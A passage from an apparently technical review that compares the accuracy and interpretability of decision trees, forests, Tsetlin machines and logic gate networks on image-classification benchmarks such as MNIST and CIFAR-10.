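The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a larger β pushes that probability closer to 0 or 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf. Each leaf holds one set of class probabilities, learned in training and the same for every image. All these quantities change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can adjust the whole tree at once. In early attempts, some nodes got stuck sending nearly every image the same way, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for using the two branches unequally. The penalty is weaker at lower levels, where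 an uneven split may be correct.

Their tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45 percent on MNIST when trained on the labels, while a convolutional network reached 99.21 percent. Distillation, which trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's output probabilities, raised its accuracy to 96.76 percent. This cut the gap to the network from 4.8 points to 2.5.

Distillation probably helps because few training images reach the lower nodes of a tree, and a network's output gives more information about each image than a label does. The label for a digit might be 4, whereas the network's output might be 70 percent for 4 and 30 percent for 9, which also shows what the digit resembles. The finished tree runs without the network, so it is still fully transparent. Panda and colleagues used only labels and hard yes-or-no tests, and their trees came within 0.6 points of the distilled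 one, so by 2026 most of the benefit of distillation was available without a network.

Some of the learned templates are easy to understand. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom separated only 3s from 8s. Its weights highlighted the two places where extra ink would close the open ends of a 3, turning it into an 8. This node's template is easier to read than a linear classifier's template for 8, which must separate 8s from all nine other digits.

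Frosst and Hinton took the prediction from the single most probable leaf, so that the templates along one path could explain it. Averaging all the leaves was slightly more accurate but would have required every node in the explanation. Even with a single leaf, a person may have to check nodes outside its path to confirm that it is the most probable, which isn't necessary with a hard tree. For example, the root might give 60 percent to the right branch, where the next node splits evenly, and 40 percent to the left, where the next node sends almost everything to one leaf. That left leaf would be the most probable, with nearly 40 percent against 30 for each leaf on the right, although the root favoured the right.

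### Combining many trees

Li, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in a survey of neural networks and trees that an image sent down the wrong branch of a hard tree cannot return to the right one. Forests reduce the resulting risk of misclassification by combining many trees that make different mistakes.

A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the images and picks each node's test from a random subset of the pixels, typically 28 out of 784 on MNIST. To classify an image, the trees vote, or the forest averages the class shares in the leaves the image reaches. *Deep Forest* (Zhou and Feng, 2017) reports 96.8 percent accuracy on MNIST for a forest of 2,000 trees, almost nine points more than a single tree of the same type.

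Boosting builds trees one after another. In the original form, each new tree gives more weight to the training images that earlier trees got wrong, and the final score is a weighted sum of the trees' outputs. XGBoost, a popular boosting program, reaches 98.0 percent accuracy on MNIST. *Pushing the Envelope of Gradient Boosting Forests via Globally-Optimized Oblique Trees* (Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2022) replaced single-pixel tests with tests on weighted sums of pixels and beat XGBoost on several image datasets and other benchmarks with far fewer trees.

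Rambhatla, Jones and Chellappa (2021), in *To Boost or not to Boost*, compared boosted trees with single trees that had the same total number of leaves. The boosted trees were clearly more accurate on the test sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the two CIFAR sets, larger single trees were more accurate on the training images but less accurate on new ones. These results are for hand-built features rather than raw pixels, because each node used one of thousands of Haar-like filters that the researchers supplied in advance. Such a filter detects simple edges and bars by adding up the pixel values in some rectangles and subtracting those in neighbouring ones.

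Rambhatla and colleagues also proved that a sum of trees can produce more distinct outputs than a single tree with the same total number of leaves. Two trees with P leaves each can produce P × P different sums, whereas one tree with 2P leaves has only 2P outputs. For their MNIST ensemble of 20 trees with 64 leaves each, the limit is 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, compared with 1,280 for a single tree of the same total size. This also makes forests hard to read, because rewriting the ensemble as one tree, with a single path for each prediction, might require a separate leaf for each of those combinations. A person could still follow every tree separately, but with 2,000 trees and about 20 tests in each, classifying a single digit would take about 40,000 comparisons.

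Deep forest stacks forests in layers. It first slides small windows over the image, and two forests classify each window. In a 20-by-20 image, a 10-by-10 window fits in 121 positions, so with ten classes the two forests produce 2,420 class probabilities. These numbers replace the pixels as input to a cascade, in which each level has eight forests of 500 trees and passes its class probabilities to the next level. Training adds levels until accuracy on held-out images stops improving.

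Zhou and Feng's deep forest reached 99.26 percent accuracy on MNIST, slightly better than the 99.05 percent of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network they retrained for comparison. Without the sliding windows, the forest reached 98.02 percent. The individual tests are still simple and the class shares have a clear meaning, but the windows require 3,000 trees and each cascade level another 4,000, too many for anyone to work through a prediction by hand.

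| Model | Size | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART (Zharmagambetov and colleagues) | 1 tree, depth 19, about 900 leaves | 88.0% | – |
| Oblique tree, TAO (Zharmagambetov and colleagues) | 1 tree, depth 8, 178 leaves | 94.7% | – |
| Oblique tree, exact gradients (Panda and colleagues) | 1 tree, depth 8 | 96.2% | – |
| Soft tree, labels only (Frosst and Hinton) | 1 tree, depth 8 | 94.5% | – |
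| Soft tree, distilled (Frosst and Hinton) | 1 tree, depth 8 | 96.8% | – |
| Random forest (Zhou and Feng) | 2,000 trees on MNIST | 96.8% | 50.2% |
| Deep forest, default (Zhou and Feng) | 4,000 trees per cascade level | 99.3% | 61.8% |
| Deep forest, boosted last level (Zhou and Feng) | as above, with boosted trees at the end | – | 69.0% |

### Why pixel tests fail on photographs

On CIFAR-10, the random forest scored 50.2 percent, 47 points below the 97 percent of convolutional networks, while the gap on MNIST is three points. Logistic regression scored 37.3 percent in the same experiment, which agrees with the rough figure of 40 percent for linear classifiers. Combining thousands of trees therefore adds about 13 points over logistic regression. The best deep forest adds another 19 but is still 28 points below convolutional networks. Zhou and Feng encoded each picture as 8,192 numbers instead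 of the usual 3,072, so their scores might differ slightly on the standard input. A single pixel tree would presumably do worse than the forest. There seem to be no published scores for pixel trees on ImageNet.

Ink at a given spot is good evidence of which digit a centred image shows, but a single pixel in a photograph is a much weaker clue. A dark pixel near the centre could be part of a black cat, a truck's tyre or the shadow under a bird, and its brightness also depends on the lighting. A tree can combine many such weak clues, but each test splits the training images between two branches, so after a dozen tests only a few images remain for choosing the next test.

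Ordinary forests also ignore which pixels are neighbours. If the pixels of every picture were shuffled in the same way, a random forest would do just as well, but a convolutional network would lose the local patterns its filters rely on. Perry, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Manifold Oblique Random Forests*, tested the importance of position with 28-by-28 pictures of randomly placed bars, all horizontal in one class and all vertical in the other. Each pixel is bright equally often in both classes, so no single-pixel test is informative by itself, and a greedy algorithm has no good basis for choosing its first test.

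To solve this, they had each node add up the pixels in a randomly chosen rectangle. A rectangle one pixel high is entirely bright or entirely dark when the bars are horizontal, but usually mixed when they are vertical, so its sum does carry information. A forest of 500 such trees beat every method that ignored position, and on MNIST it was the most accurate of the non-convolutional methods they tried. The rectangles resemble Haar-like filters, so here too the designers supplied some knowledge about images.

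Even these rectangles have fixed positions, so a node that detects an ear in the top left will miss the same ear elsewhere. Deep forest's sliding windows partly solve this, since the same trees examine every position, but the next layer again treats each position as a separate input. *Improved Multiclass AdaBoost for Image Classification* (Zharmagambetov, Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán) describes boosted trees as powerful image classifiers when they receive good features. Neural-backed decision trees test a deep network's features instead of pixels.

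Pixel forests have an advantage over convolutional networks when labelled images are scarce. *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* (2021) compared the two on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random forests were more accurate with few training images, but ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, had overtaken them by 10,000 images, a fifth of the full training set. The forests' early lead was smaller when there were more classes.

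## How accurate are the logical rules learned by Tsetlin machines?

A path through a decision tree is a rule that joins several pixel tests with "and". Tsetlin machines use rules of the same kind, but apply all of them to every image and count their votes. Any training image can help improve any rule, whereas the lower nodes of a tree learn only from the few images that reach them. Granmo (2018) introduced the method in *The Tsetlin Machine*, building on simple learning devices that M. L. Tsetlin developed in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

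### From pixels to votes

The machine first turns each pixel into one or more bits by thresholding. Each bit x_k has a negation ¬x_k, which is 1 when x_k is 0. Bits and negated bits together are known as literals, and a clause is an AND of some of them:

C(x) = l_1 ∧ l_2 ∧ … ∧ l_n

A clause matches a picture only if all its literals are 1. Each class has its own clauses, half of which vote for the class and half against it. A class's score is the number of matching clauses that vote for it minus the number that vote against it, and the machine picks the class with the highest score. Many later versions also give each clause a whole-number weight.

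The two-by-two pictures of bars need only four clauses. With the pixels in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, they are:

- for "vertical": x_1 ∧ ¬x_2
- for "vertical": ¬x_1 ∧ x_2
- against "vertical": x_1 ∧ x_2
- against "vertical": ¬x_1 ∧ ¬x_2

A picture with the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 at a threshold of 0.5. The clause x_1 ∧ ¬x_2 matches because the top left is bright and the top right is dark. The other three clauses each contain a literal that is 0, so the score is +1 and the label is "vertical". The right, top and bottom bars each match one of the other clauses. The machine therefore labels all four pictures correctly, which no linear classifier can do.

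Granmo's machine learned these same four clauses from much noisier data. Each example had twelve bits, ten of them random, and 40 percent of the training labels were wrong. The machine averaged 99.3 percent accuracy on test data with correct labels, while logistic regression got 49.8 percent, about the same as random guessing.

### Learning by reward and penalty

Every clause has one Tsetlin automaton for each literal. The automaton is just a counter that runs from 1 to 2N, and the literal belongs to the clause when the counter is above N. Training moves these counters up or down one step at a time. For a clause that votes for a class, the rules are:

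- If the picture belongs to the class and the clause matches, the counters of literals that are 1 go up with probability (s − 1)/s, and those of literals that are 0 go down with probability 1/s.
- If the picture belongs to the class and the clause doesn't match, all its counters go down with probability 1/s.
- If the picture belongs to another class and the clause matches, the counters of all excluded literals that are 0 go up.

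Clauses that vote against the class follow the same rules with the two kinds of picture swapped. A larger value of the setting s makes clauses more detailed, with more literals in each.

Suppose a clause for "vertical" contains only x_1. It wrongly matches the top bar (1, 1, 0, 0), so the counters of the four literals that are 0 for this image (¬x_1, ¬x_2, x_3 and x_4) each go up by one. If N is 3 and only the counter of ¬x_2 was at 3, that literal now enters the clause. The new clause, x_1 ∧ ¬x_2, no longer matches the top bar but still matches the left one.

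If every clause learned from every picture, they might all end up alike. The machine therefore adjusts each clause only with a certain probability, which depends on the class score v and a target T:

(T − v)/2T for pictures of the class, and (T + v)/2T for other pictures

Here v is kept between −T and T. Once a picture of the class gets T net votes, it causes no further changes, which leaves the remaining clauses available for other patterns.

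### Digits and clothing

Granmo trained a Tsetlin machine with 4,000 clauses per class, or 40,000 in all, on MNIST pixels thresholded at 0.3. It reached 98.2 percent accuracy, about the same as XGBoost and 1.7 points below the best convolutional networks. But its clauses miss a stroke that has moved, because each literal refers to a fixed pixel, as each test in a pixel tree does.

Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues (2019), in *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, addressed this by testing each clause on small patches of the image. A 10-by-10 patch fits into an MNIST image in 361 positions, and the clause matches the image if it matches at least one patch:

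C(x) = C(patch 1) ∨ C(patch 2) ∨ … ∨ C(patch 361)

The patch's coordinates are also available as bits, so a clause can require, say, a curve in the upper right of the image.

On three-by-three pictures, the two clauses for "vertical" now match a full-height bar in any column. A bar in the middle column makes each row 0, 1, 0. The two right-hand patches have a bright pixel followed by a dark one in their top row, so x_1 ∧ ¬x_2 matches. In a picture of a full-width horizontal bar, no row has a bright pixel beside a dark one, so neither clause matches any patch.

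The most careful measurement is in *torchtsetlin*, where Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026) compared their own software with five existing Tsetlin libraries. They fixed the protocol in advance, used previously published settings without tuning and reported accuracy after the last pass over the training data. Reporting the pass that scored best on the test images would have overstated accuracy. Their convolutional machine, with 2,000 clauses per class, reached 99.11 percent on the digits in MNIST and 90.06 percent on the clothing in Fashion-MNIST. The other libraries that could run the MNIST test scored between 98.94 and 99.12 percent, so the result there doesn't depend on one program. The best convolutional networks score 0.8 points higher on MNIST and 6.1 points higher on Fashion-MNIST.

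Adding more clauses improves accuracy on digits only slightly. In the 2019 experiments, going from 250 to 8,000 clauses per class raised MNIST accuracy from 98.8 to 99.3 percent. Thambawita and colleagues tried up to 64,000 clauses per class, and accuracy stayed below 99.3 percent.

The bits behind the Fashion-MNIST score come from adaptive thresholding, which compares each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, so each bit depends on a whole neighbourhood and partly acts as an edge detector. The result on raw pixels is about the same, since a machine that used plain thermometer encoding scored 90.6 percent in Granmo's *TMComposites* (2023).

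Hnilov (2025), in *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine*, got the highest Tsetlin score on Fashion-MNIST, 94.68 percent, after running fixed edge-detection filters over the images, so it is not a raw-pixel result. He also let clauses match partially, with each failed literal reducing the clause's vote. His smallest model got 92.18 percent with two clauses per class, but each clause could hold about 1,200 literals. At that setting, a clause's vote is the number of its literals that match, so the model is close to a linear classifier on edge maps.

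### Colour photographs

In *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine*, Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025) expect a single convolutional machine to be 60 to 70 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. Their own reached 65 percent with 2,000 clauses per class, 3-by-3 patches and eight thermometer levels for each colour. The vote totals were a useful measure of confidence, as the machine was right on 93.2 percent of the 1,231 test images where it was most certain.

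Larger Tsetlin machines are more accurate. Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024), in *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, trained one on thermometer-encoded colours with 5-by-5 patches. Its accuracy rose from 64.5 percent with 2,000 clauses to 75.4 percent with 64,000. This raw-pixel result is six points above the best deep forest and about 22 below convolutional networks. Each doubling of the clauses added roughly two points. Even if that rate continued, the machine would need more than 100 million clauses to reach 97 percent.

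A composite of 22 such machines reached the record accuracy of 82.8 percent. The machines differ in how they turn the image into bits, in patch size and in whether their training images included mirrored copies. The composite divides each machine's class scores by the difference between that machine's highest and lowest scores, then adds up the results. Machines that are confident about an image therefore have more influence on its label. In *TMComposites*, a machine with adaptive thresholding was most confident about images with large, clear shapes, while one with colour thermometers was most confident about images with distinctive colour textures.

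Grønningsæter and colleagues gave their 22 machines these inputs:

| Input | Machines | Best accuracy alone | Raw pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour thermometers, evenly spaced levels | 6 | 75.4% | yes |
| Colour thermometers, levels fitted to the image | 6 | 73.3% | yes |
| One threshold per colour, fitted to the image | 2 | 65.7% | yes |
| Adaptive thresholds from each pixel's surroundings | 4 | 70.3% | borderline |
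| Gradient histograms (counts of edge directions) | 2 | 68.5% | no |
| Canny edge maps (thin outlines) | 2 | 62.4% | no |

Since four of the 22 machines receive hand-built features, 82.8 percent is not a raw-pixel score. Grønningsæter and colleagues did not report the composite's accuracy without those four. *TMComposites* reports that removing the gradient histograms from a composite of four machines lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.1 to 71.7 percent. Hand-built features are a smaller share of the larger composite's inputs, so removing them would probably lower accuracy less, and it might still reach about 80 percent. The highest score measured on strictly raw pixels remains the single machine's 75.4 percent.

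The same four-machine composite scored 52.2 percent on CIFAR-100, or 50.3 percent without gradient histograms. The best single machine on thermometer-encoded colours scored 43.4 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for the small convolutional network trained from scratch. Gradient histograms were the best single input in that study on CIFAR-10, at 63.5 percent, but by far the worst on CIFAR-100, at 25.4 percent.

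The gap is much smaller on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity faces. In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) shrank the faces to 64 by 64 pixels and predicted seven attributes, such as whether the person was smiling. Their machine averaged 86.5 percent accuracy, compared with 88.8 percent for the convolutional network ResNet-50 on the same data. But these are yes-or-no questions on a balanced subset, so guessing gets about half of them right. The faces are also aligned, so the mouth is always in roughly the same place, much as MNIST digits are centred. Nobody seems to have published a Tsetlin score for ImageNet.

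### What a reader can see

A single clause is easy to display as a grid in which each pixel must be bright, must be dark or doesn't matter. Granmo and colleagues printed several 10-by-10 examples from their MNIST machine, including four that together trace the corners of a 0. They picked these as illustrations from 8,000 clauses per class. A prediction depends on all the clauses that match, and Shende and colleagues note that one clause cannot explain it without the others.

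Their method therefore combines many clauses into one picture. To explain a single prediction, it finds every patch that a clause matches and draws the clause's literals there, multiplied by the clause's weight. The drawings add up to a map that is red where the clauses required bright pixels, blue where they required dark ones and black where they required nothing. For digits, the red areas form the digit's shape. For faces, the maps are in colour and show recognisable features, whereas the usual heatmap for a neural network shows only which regions mattered.

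A second kind of map summarises a whole class. It is only approximate, because a convolutional clause may match in many positions. Shende and colleagues draw each clause in every permitted position, weighted by how often it matched there during training. The maps for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" look similar because the two attributes often occur together.

These pictures come from 2,500 clauses for MNIST, where the machine reached 98.5 percent accuracy, and 25,000 for CelebA. Checking every MNIST clause against all 361 patches would take about 900,000 comparisons, or 52 days at five seconds each. Position bits rule out many of them at once, but the full calculation is still far too long to do by hand.

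The maps are simple enough to read because they leave out much of the logic. Because they show averages, they cannot show that all of a clause's conditions must hold at once. In a class map for "vertical", for example, the clause x_1 ∧ ¬x_2 adds red at the top left and blue at the top right, while ¬x_1 ∧ x_2 adds the reverse. If the two clauses have equal weights, the colours cancel and the map is blank, even though the clauses identify vertical bars perfectly.

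The maps also leave out clauses that vote against a class, which can be just as important. Helin and colleagues counted the matching clauses for one CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship. Every class, even "ship", had some clauses voting against it, and the animal classes had the most. Most of the evidence was against the picture showing an animal, and the votes did not settle whether it showed a ship or a car. A map of the votes for "ship" would not show either of these things. Shende and colleagues did not test whether people who see the maps can predict what the machine will do.

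## How accurate are networks made only of logic gates?

A logic gate network can combine bits in more ways than a Tsetlin clause, which can join them only with "and". It also stacks the combinations in layers, whereas a Tsetlin machine adds up its clauses' votes directly. Each node in the network is a gate that takes two bits and returns one. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR (which returns 1 if exactly one input is 1), as well as gates that pass on one input unchanged or always return the same value.

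A single XOR gate correctly classifies the two-by-two pictures of bars, for which the Tsetlin machine needed four clauses. The gate takes the top-left and top-right pixels and returns 1 for the left and right bars and 0 for the top and bottom bars.

### How a node learns its gate

Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, but no small step leads from AND to OR. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, got around this by letting bits take any value from 0 to 1 during training. They read each value as the probability that the bit is 1, and replaced each gate with a formula for the probability that its output is 1:

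- AND: ab
- OR: a + b − ab
- XOR: a + b − 2ab

Each node computes all 16 formulas and mixes the results:

output = Σ p_i f_i(a, b)

Here f_i is the formula for gate i, and p_i is its share in the mixture. Each node has its own 16 weights, which training adjusts and the softmax converts into shares. The program picks each gate's two inputs at random before training and keeps them fixed.

Suppose a node receives the top two pixels of the bar pictures and should return 1 for vertical bars. Its weights are 2 for XOR, 1 for OR and 0 for AND, and the other 13 are low enough to ignore. The softmax turns these into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a left bar with top pixels of 0.9 and 0.1, the three gates give 0.82, 0.91 and 0.09, so the output is

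0.67 × 0.82 + 0.24 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.78

The output should be 1, so training raises the weights of XOR and OR, which gave more than 0.78, and lowers the weight of AND. For a top bar with both pixels at 0.9, XOR gives 0.18, OR gives 0.99 and AND gives 0.81. The output is 0.43 but should be 0, so training raises XOR's weight and lowers the other two. After many steps, XOR has nearly all the weight, and the finished network keeps only that gate.

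Petersen and colleagues lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy on MNIST in this final rounding, which keeps only each node's most probable gate. But that gate isn't always the closest match to what the node was computing. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a node with probabilities of 0.4 for "pass on a", 0.3 for "pass on b" and 0.3 for OR. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the node returns 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. These outputs are closest to OR, but rounding keeps "pass on a". Rüttgers and colleagues avoid this by learning the gate's four outputs directly and rounding each one, which also cuts the number of weights per gate from 16 to 4.

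Gerlach (2026) proved in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that rounding can fail even when every gate puts most of its weight on one function. Suppose 1,000 gates each put 90 percent of their weight on "always 0" and 10 percent on "always 1". Their outputs add up to 100 during training and to 0 after rounding. The loss of accuracy in Gerlach's experiments was modest. One network scored 64.6 percent on CIFAR-10 when rounded at the end of training, and 66.3 percent when its gates were fixed gradually during training.

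### Counting bits for each class

The last layer divides its gates equally among the classes. With 64,000 gates and ten classes, each class has 6,400, and its score is the number of those gates that return 1. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

During training, the network divides the counts by a number τ, the temperature, before applying the softmax. This does not change which class wins, but it strongly affects what the network learns. In *From MNIST to ImageNet*, Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on MNIST at different temperatures and got 92.2 percent accuracy at τ = 1 and 98.3 percent at τ = 30. At τ = 1, many output gates ended up always returning the same bit or switching together, so they added little evidence.

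### Learning the wiring

With random wiring, the 2022 design needed 384,000 gates to reach 98.47 percent accuracy on MNIST. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, published in July 2026, learns the wiring as well. Each gate input starts with a weighted connection to every output of the previous layer, and the finished network keeps only the strongest one. A single layer of 8,000 gates reached 98.45 percent, and two such layers reached 98.92 percent, one point below the best convolutional networks. The paper's main results are the highest test accuracy seen during training, so these figures may be slightly too high.

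The same method works with lookup tables, which generalise gates to more inputs. A table with six inputs stores an output bit for each of the 64 possible input patterns. Two layers of 2,000 such tables reached 98.88 percent accuracy.

*LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) learns the connection for each gate input from a few random candidates. With 32 candidates, two layers of 16,000 gates reached 98.95 percent on MNIST, after training on rotated and distorted copies of the digits. On CIFAR-10, a network with 256,000 gates reached 60.98 percent. Learned wiring therefore saves many gates, but it did not bring accuracy on photographs much closer to that of convolutional networks.

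### Convolution with small trees of gates

Random wiring is poorly suited to photographs because a gate rarely receives two neighbouring pixels, and a pattern learned in one part of the image has to be learned again in every other part. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a convolutional version, reports that the 2022 networks reached at most 62 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

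In the convolutional version, a small tree of gates takes the place of a filter. A tree with two levels computes

f_3(f_1(a_1, a_2), f_2(a_3, a_4))

The program picks the four inputs at random from a small window, typically three pixels by three, and applies the same tree at every position in the image. Suppose a_1 and a_2 are two pixels in one column, and a_3 and a_4 are their neighbours to the right. If f_1 is AND, f_2 is NOR (which returns 1 only if both inputs are 0) and f_3 is AND, the tree detects a vertical edge by returning 1 wherever two bright pixels have two dark ones to their right.

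OR pooling then divides the grid of results into two-by-two blocks and keeps one bit for each, which is 1 if the tree returned 1 anywhere in the block. An edge can therefore move by a pixel within its block without changing the result. The CIFAR-10 network repeats these two steps four times with three-level trees, then finishes with randomly wired layers and the count.

Such a network has 23 levels of gates, and the original training method did not work well beyond six. Before training, each node mixes all 16 gates and returns about 0.5 whatever its inputs are, so a deep stack of nodes passes on almost no information. Petersen and colleagues solved this by starting each node with about 90 percent of its weight on the gate that passes on its first input unchanged. Training then replaces that gate where another one is more useful.

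The largest network, with 61 million gates, reached 86.29 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is 11 points above the best single Tsetlin machine and about 11 points below convolutional networks. A version with fewer than 29 million gates reached 85 percent, so more than doubling the size added only about 1 point.

The 2024 network's score may not be strictly a raw-pixel score. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added the outputs of fixed low-level feature detectors to the input of one of their networks, and wrote that they were following the 2024 design. Later convolutional gate networks have been less accurate. Those of Brändle, Park, Gerlach and their colleagues scored between 59 and 71 percent on CIFAR-10, though many were much smaller.

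### The test on ImageNet

Brändle and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested whether counting bits still works with hundreds of classes, since each class then gets fewer output gates. Their standard gate network had six randomly wired layers of 64,000 gates. They also tested convolutional gate networks based on the 2024 design. For comparison, they trained plain neural networks with three fully connected layers of 256, 512 or 1,024 units on the same data.

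The paper's appendix gives these accuracies for thresholded images. The table shows the plain network at its best width and each gate network at its best temperature, so all of their accuracies are slightly higher than they would be in a blind test.

| Dataset | Classes | Plain network | Randomly wired gates | Convolutional gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 78.9% | 81.8% | 87.4% |
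| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 10 | 93.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| EMNIST Letters | 26 | 87.7% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| EMNIST Balanced (letters and digits) | 47 | 80.9% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 49.9% | 54.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 22.8% | 22.9% | 31.0% |

The Fashion-MNIST scores are low partly because a single threshold removes most of the shading. With continuous pixel values, both the plain and the randomly wired networks reached about 89 percent.

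To test bit counting separately, the researchers made artificial classes that are easy to tell apart. Each class fixes 5 to 40 of 784 bits and leaves the others random. The plain network with 512 units per layer fell to about 50 percent accuracy at 1,000 to 2,000 classes. A gate network with 256,000 gates per layer and only 32 output bits per class remained more accurate, even at 2,000 classes. Counting bits can therefore handle thousands of classes when the patterns are simple.

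The result was different on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Three thresholds per colour value turned each image into 9,216 bits, and the gate network again had 256,000 gates per layer. With up to about 100 classes, it came close to the plain network at τ = 100. With more classes, no setting matched the plain network, and doubling each layer to 512,000 gates made no significant difference.

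The paper plots these accuracies but does not give the numbers, so the exact gap between them and the 59.0 percent scored by Chrabaszcz and colleagues' convolutional network is unknown. The gap must be large, because the plain network itself classifies photographs poorly. With 512 units per layer, it scored 20.9 percent on CIFAR-100, 55 points below a small convolutional network.

Brändle and colleagues suggest two causes: photographs of one class vary far more than the artificial patterns do, and each output bit depends on very little of the image. A gate has two inputs, so an output bit can depend on at most 2 bits after one layer, 4 after two and 2⁶ = 64 after six. That is 0.7 percent of a photograph's 9,216 input bits, compared with 8 percent of the 784 bits in an artificial image. A class score adds up many output bits, so it can draw on much more of the image, but no single output bit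 can detect a pattern that requires checking more than 64 input bits together.

### Why more layers and more gates help so little

*On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of randomly wired networks on CIFAR-10, with 128,000 gates per layer, fell from 57.0 percent with 4 layers to 55.7 percent with 80. Eighty layers are more than enough for an output to depend on every input bit, so the small receptive field is probably not the main problem.

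They blame the way random wiring mixes the training signals. In a deep network, an early gate affects nearly every output, and the corrections it receives from them largely conflict or fade. They instead arrange the gates in separate chains. Each gate takes one input from the previous gate in its chain and the other directly from the image, chosen from 32 candidate bits. Accuracy then rose with depth, from 57.3 percent with 4 layers to 59.6 percent with 80. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 28.8 to 30.6 percent.

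These results also suggest that which input bits an output can depend on matters more than how many. With 4 layers, an output can depend on at most 5 input bits in the chained network and 16 in the randomly wired one, but the two networks were about equally accurate.

Rüttgers and colleagues also found that adding layers improves accuracy only up to a point. With the original 16 weights per gate, a randomly wired network levelled off at about 28 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, even with 20 times as many layers. Learning each gate's four outputs directly gave better results, but these also stopped improving as layers were added. Using more thresholds per pixel improved a small convolutional neural network but not a convolutional gate network. They suspect that random wiring keeps the gates from using the finer brightness levels.

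Park and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off as they added trees to each convolutional layer. They attribute this to trees duplicating one another. A tree with three levels has seven gates, each described by four bits that give its output for every possible input, so the whole tree is described by 28 bits. Two trees in the same layer differed in 3.05 of these bits on average in a narrow network, and in 1.86 in a network with four times as many trees per layer. However, this measure ignores which pixels the trees receive, so two trees that count as identical may still detect different things.

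To make the trees more varied, Park and colleagues added a small circuit that chooses one of several groups of gates for each image. Accuracy rose from 68.6 to 70.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 10.55 to 13.35 percent on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64 images. Guessing would get 0.5 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Adding layers did not help.

The same paper reports 62.5 percent on CIFAR-100, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. It is twice the 31 percent that Brändle's and An's groups reached, and only 8 points below the paper's own CIFAR-10 score. By comparison, the small convolutional network trained from scratch scores 18 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and a composite of four Tsetlin machines scores 23 points lower. Park and colleagues used twice as many thresholds for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10, but Rüttgers and colleagues found no benefit from extra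 thresholds. Park and colleagues also added feature detectors to the input, which may explain part of the difference, but this means that 62.5 percent is not a raw-pixel score. About 31 percent is a safer figure for raw pixels, 45 points below the small convolutional network.

| Gate network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random wiring, 2022 (Petersen and colleagues) | 62% | – |
| Convolutional, 61 million gates, 2024 (Petersen and colleagues) | 86.3% | – |
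| Learned wiring, 256,000 gates (Fojcik and colleagues) | 61.0% | – |
| Convolutional (Brändle and colleagues) | 65.2% | 31.0% |
| Separate chains, 80 layers (An and colleagues) | 59.6% | 30.6% |
| Convolutional, gates chosen for each image (Park and colleagues) | 70.3% | 62.5%, with added feature detectors |
| Convolutional, best of several versions (Gerlach) | 71.4% | – |

### What people can read and prove

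Each gate is one of 16 known functions, so anyone can state exactly what a finished gate network does. In a six-layer network, the formula for one output bit has at most 63 gates and would fit on a page. A reader could work through that formula for one image but could not check every possible input, because there can be as many as 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

Some trained circuits are simpler than they look. In one of An and colleagues' 100-layer networks for CIFAR-10, 88.4 percent of the gates only pass on the result of the previous gate in the chain. Without these gates, a typical output is a formula with about a dozen input bits. The network has 12,000 outputs, 1,200 for each class.

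Short formulas can still be meaningless to a person. For example, a formula might test whether a pixel near the top is fairly red or a pixel near the bottom is fairly blue, but not both. A reader can understand each test without seeing what the formula has to do with a frog or a truck. A Tsetlin clause can at least be drawn as a picture, since it lists pixels that must be bright or dark. A formula with several XOR gates can't be drawn this way, because whether a bright pixel counts for or against the class depends on the other pixels.

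Gate networks are better suited to proofs. For example, with thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, changing a pixel from 0.55 to 0.70 changes no bits, so the label is guaranteed to stay the same.

Stronger guarantees require a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. For example, a solver could find a way to change the network's label for an image by flipping at most five bits, or prove that there is none. Fojcik and colleagues credit Kresse and colleagues with showing that SAT solvers can prove robustness and fairness properties of gate networks. But no known method solves all such problems quickly, so a proof that is feasible for a small circuit may not be feasible for one with 61 million gates.

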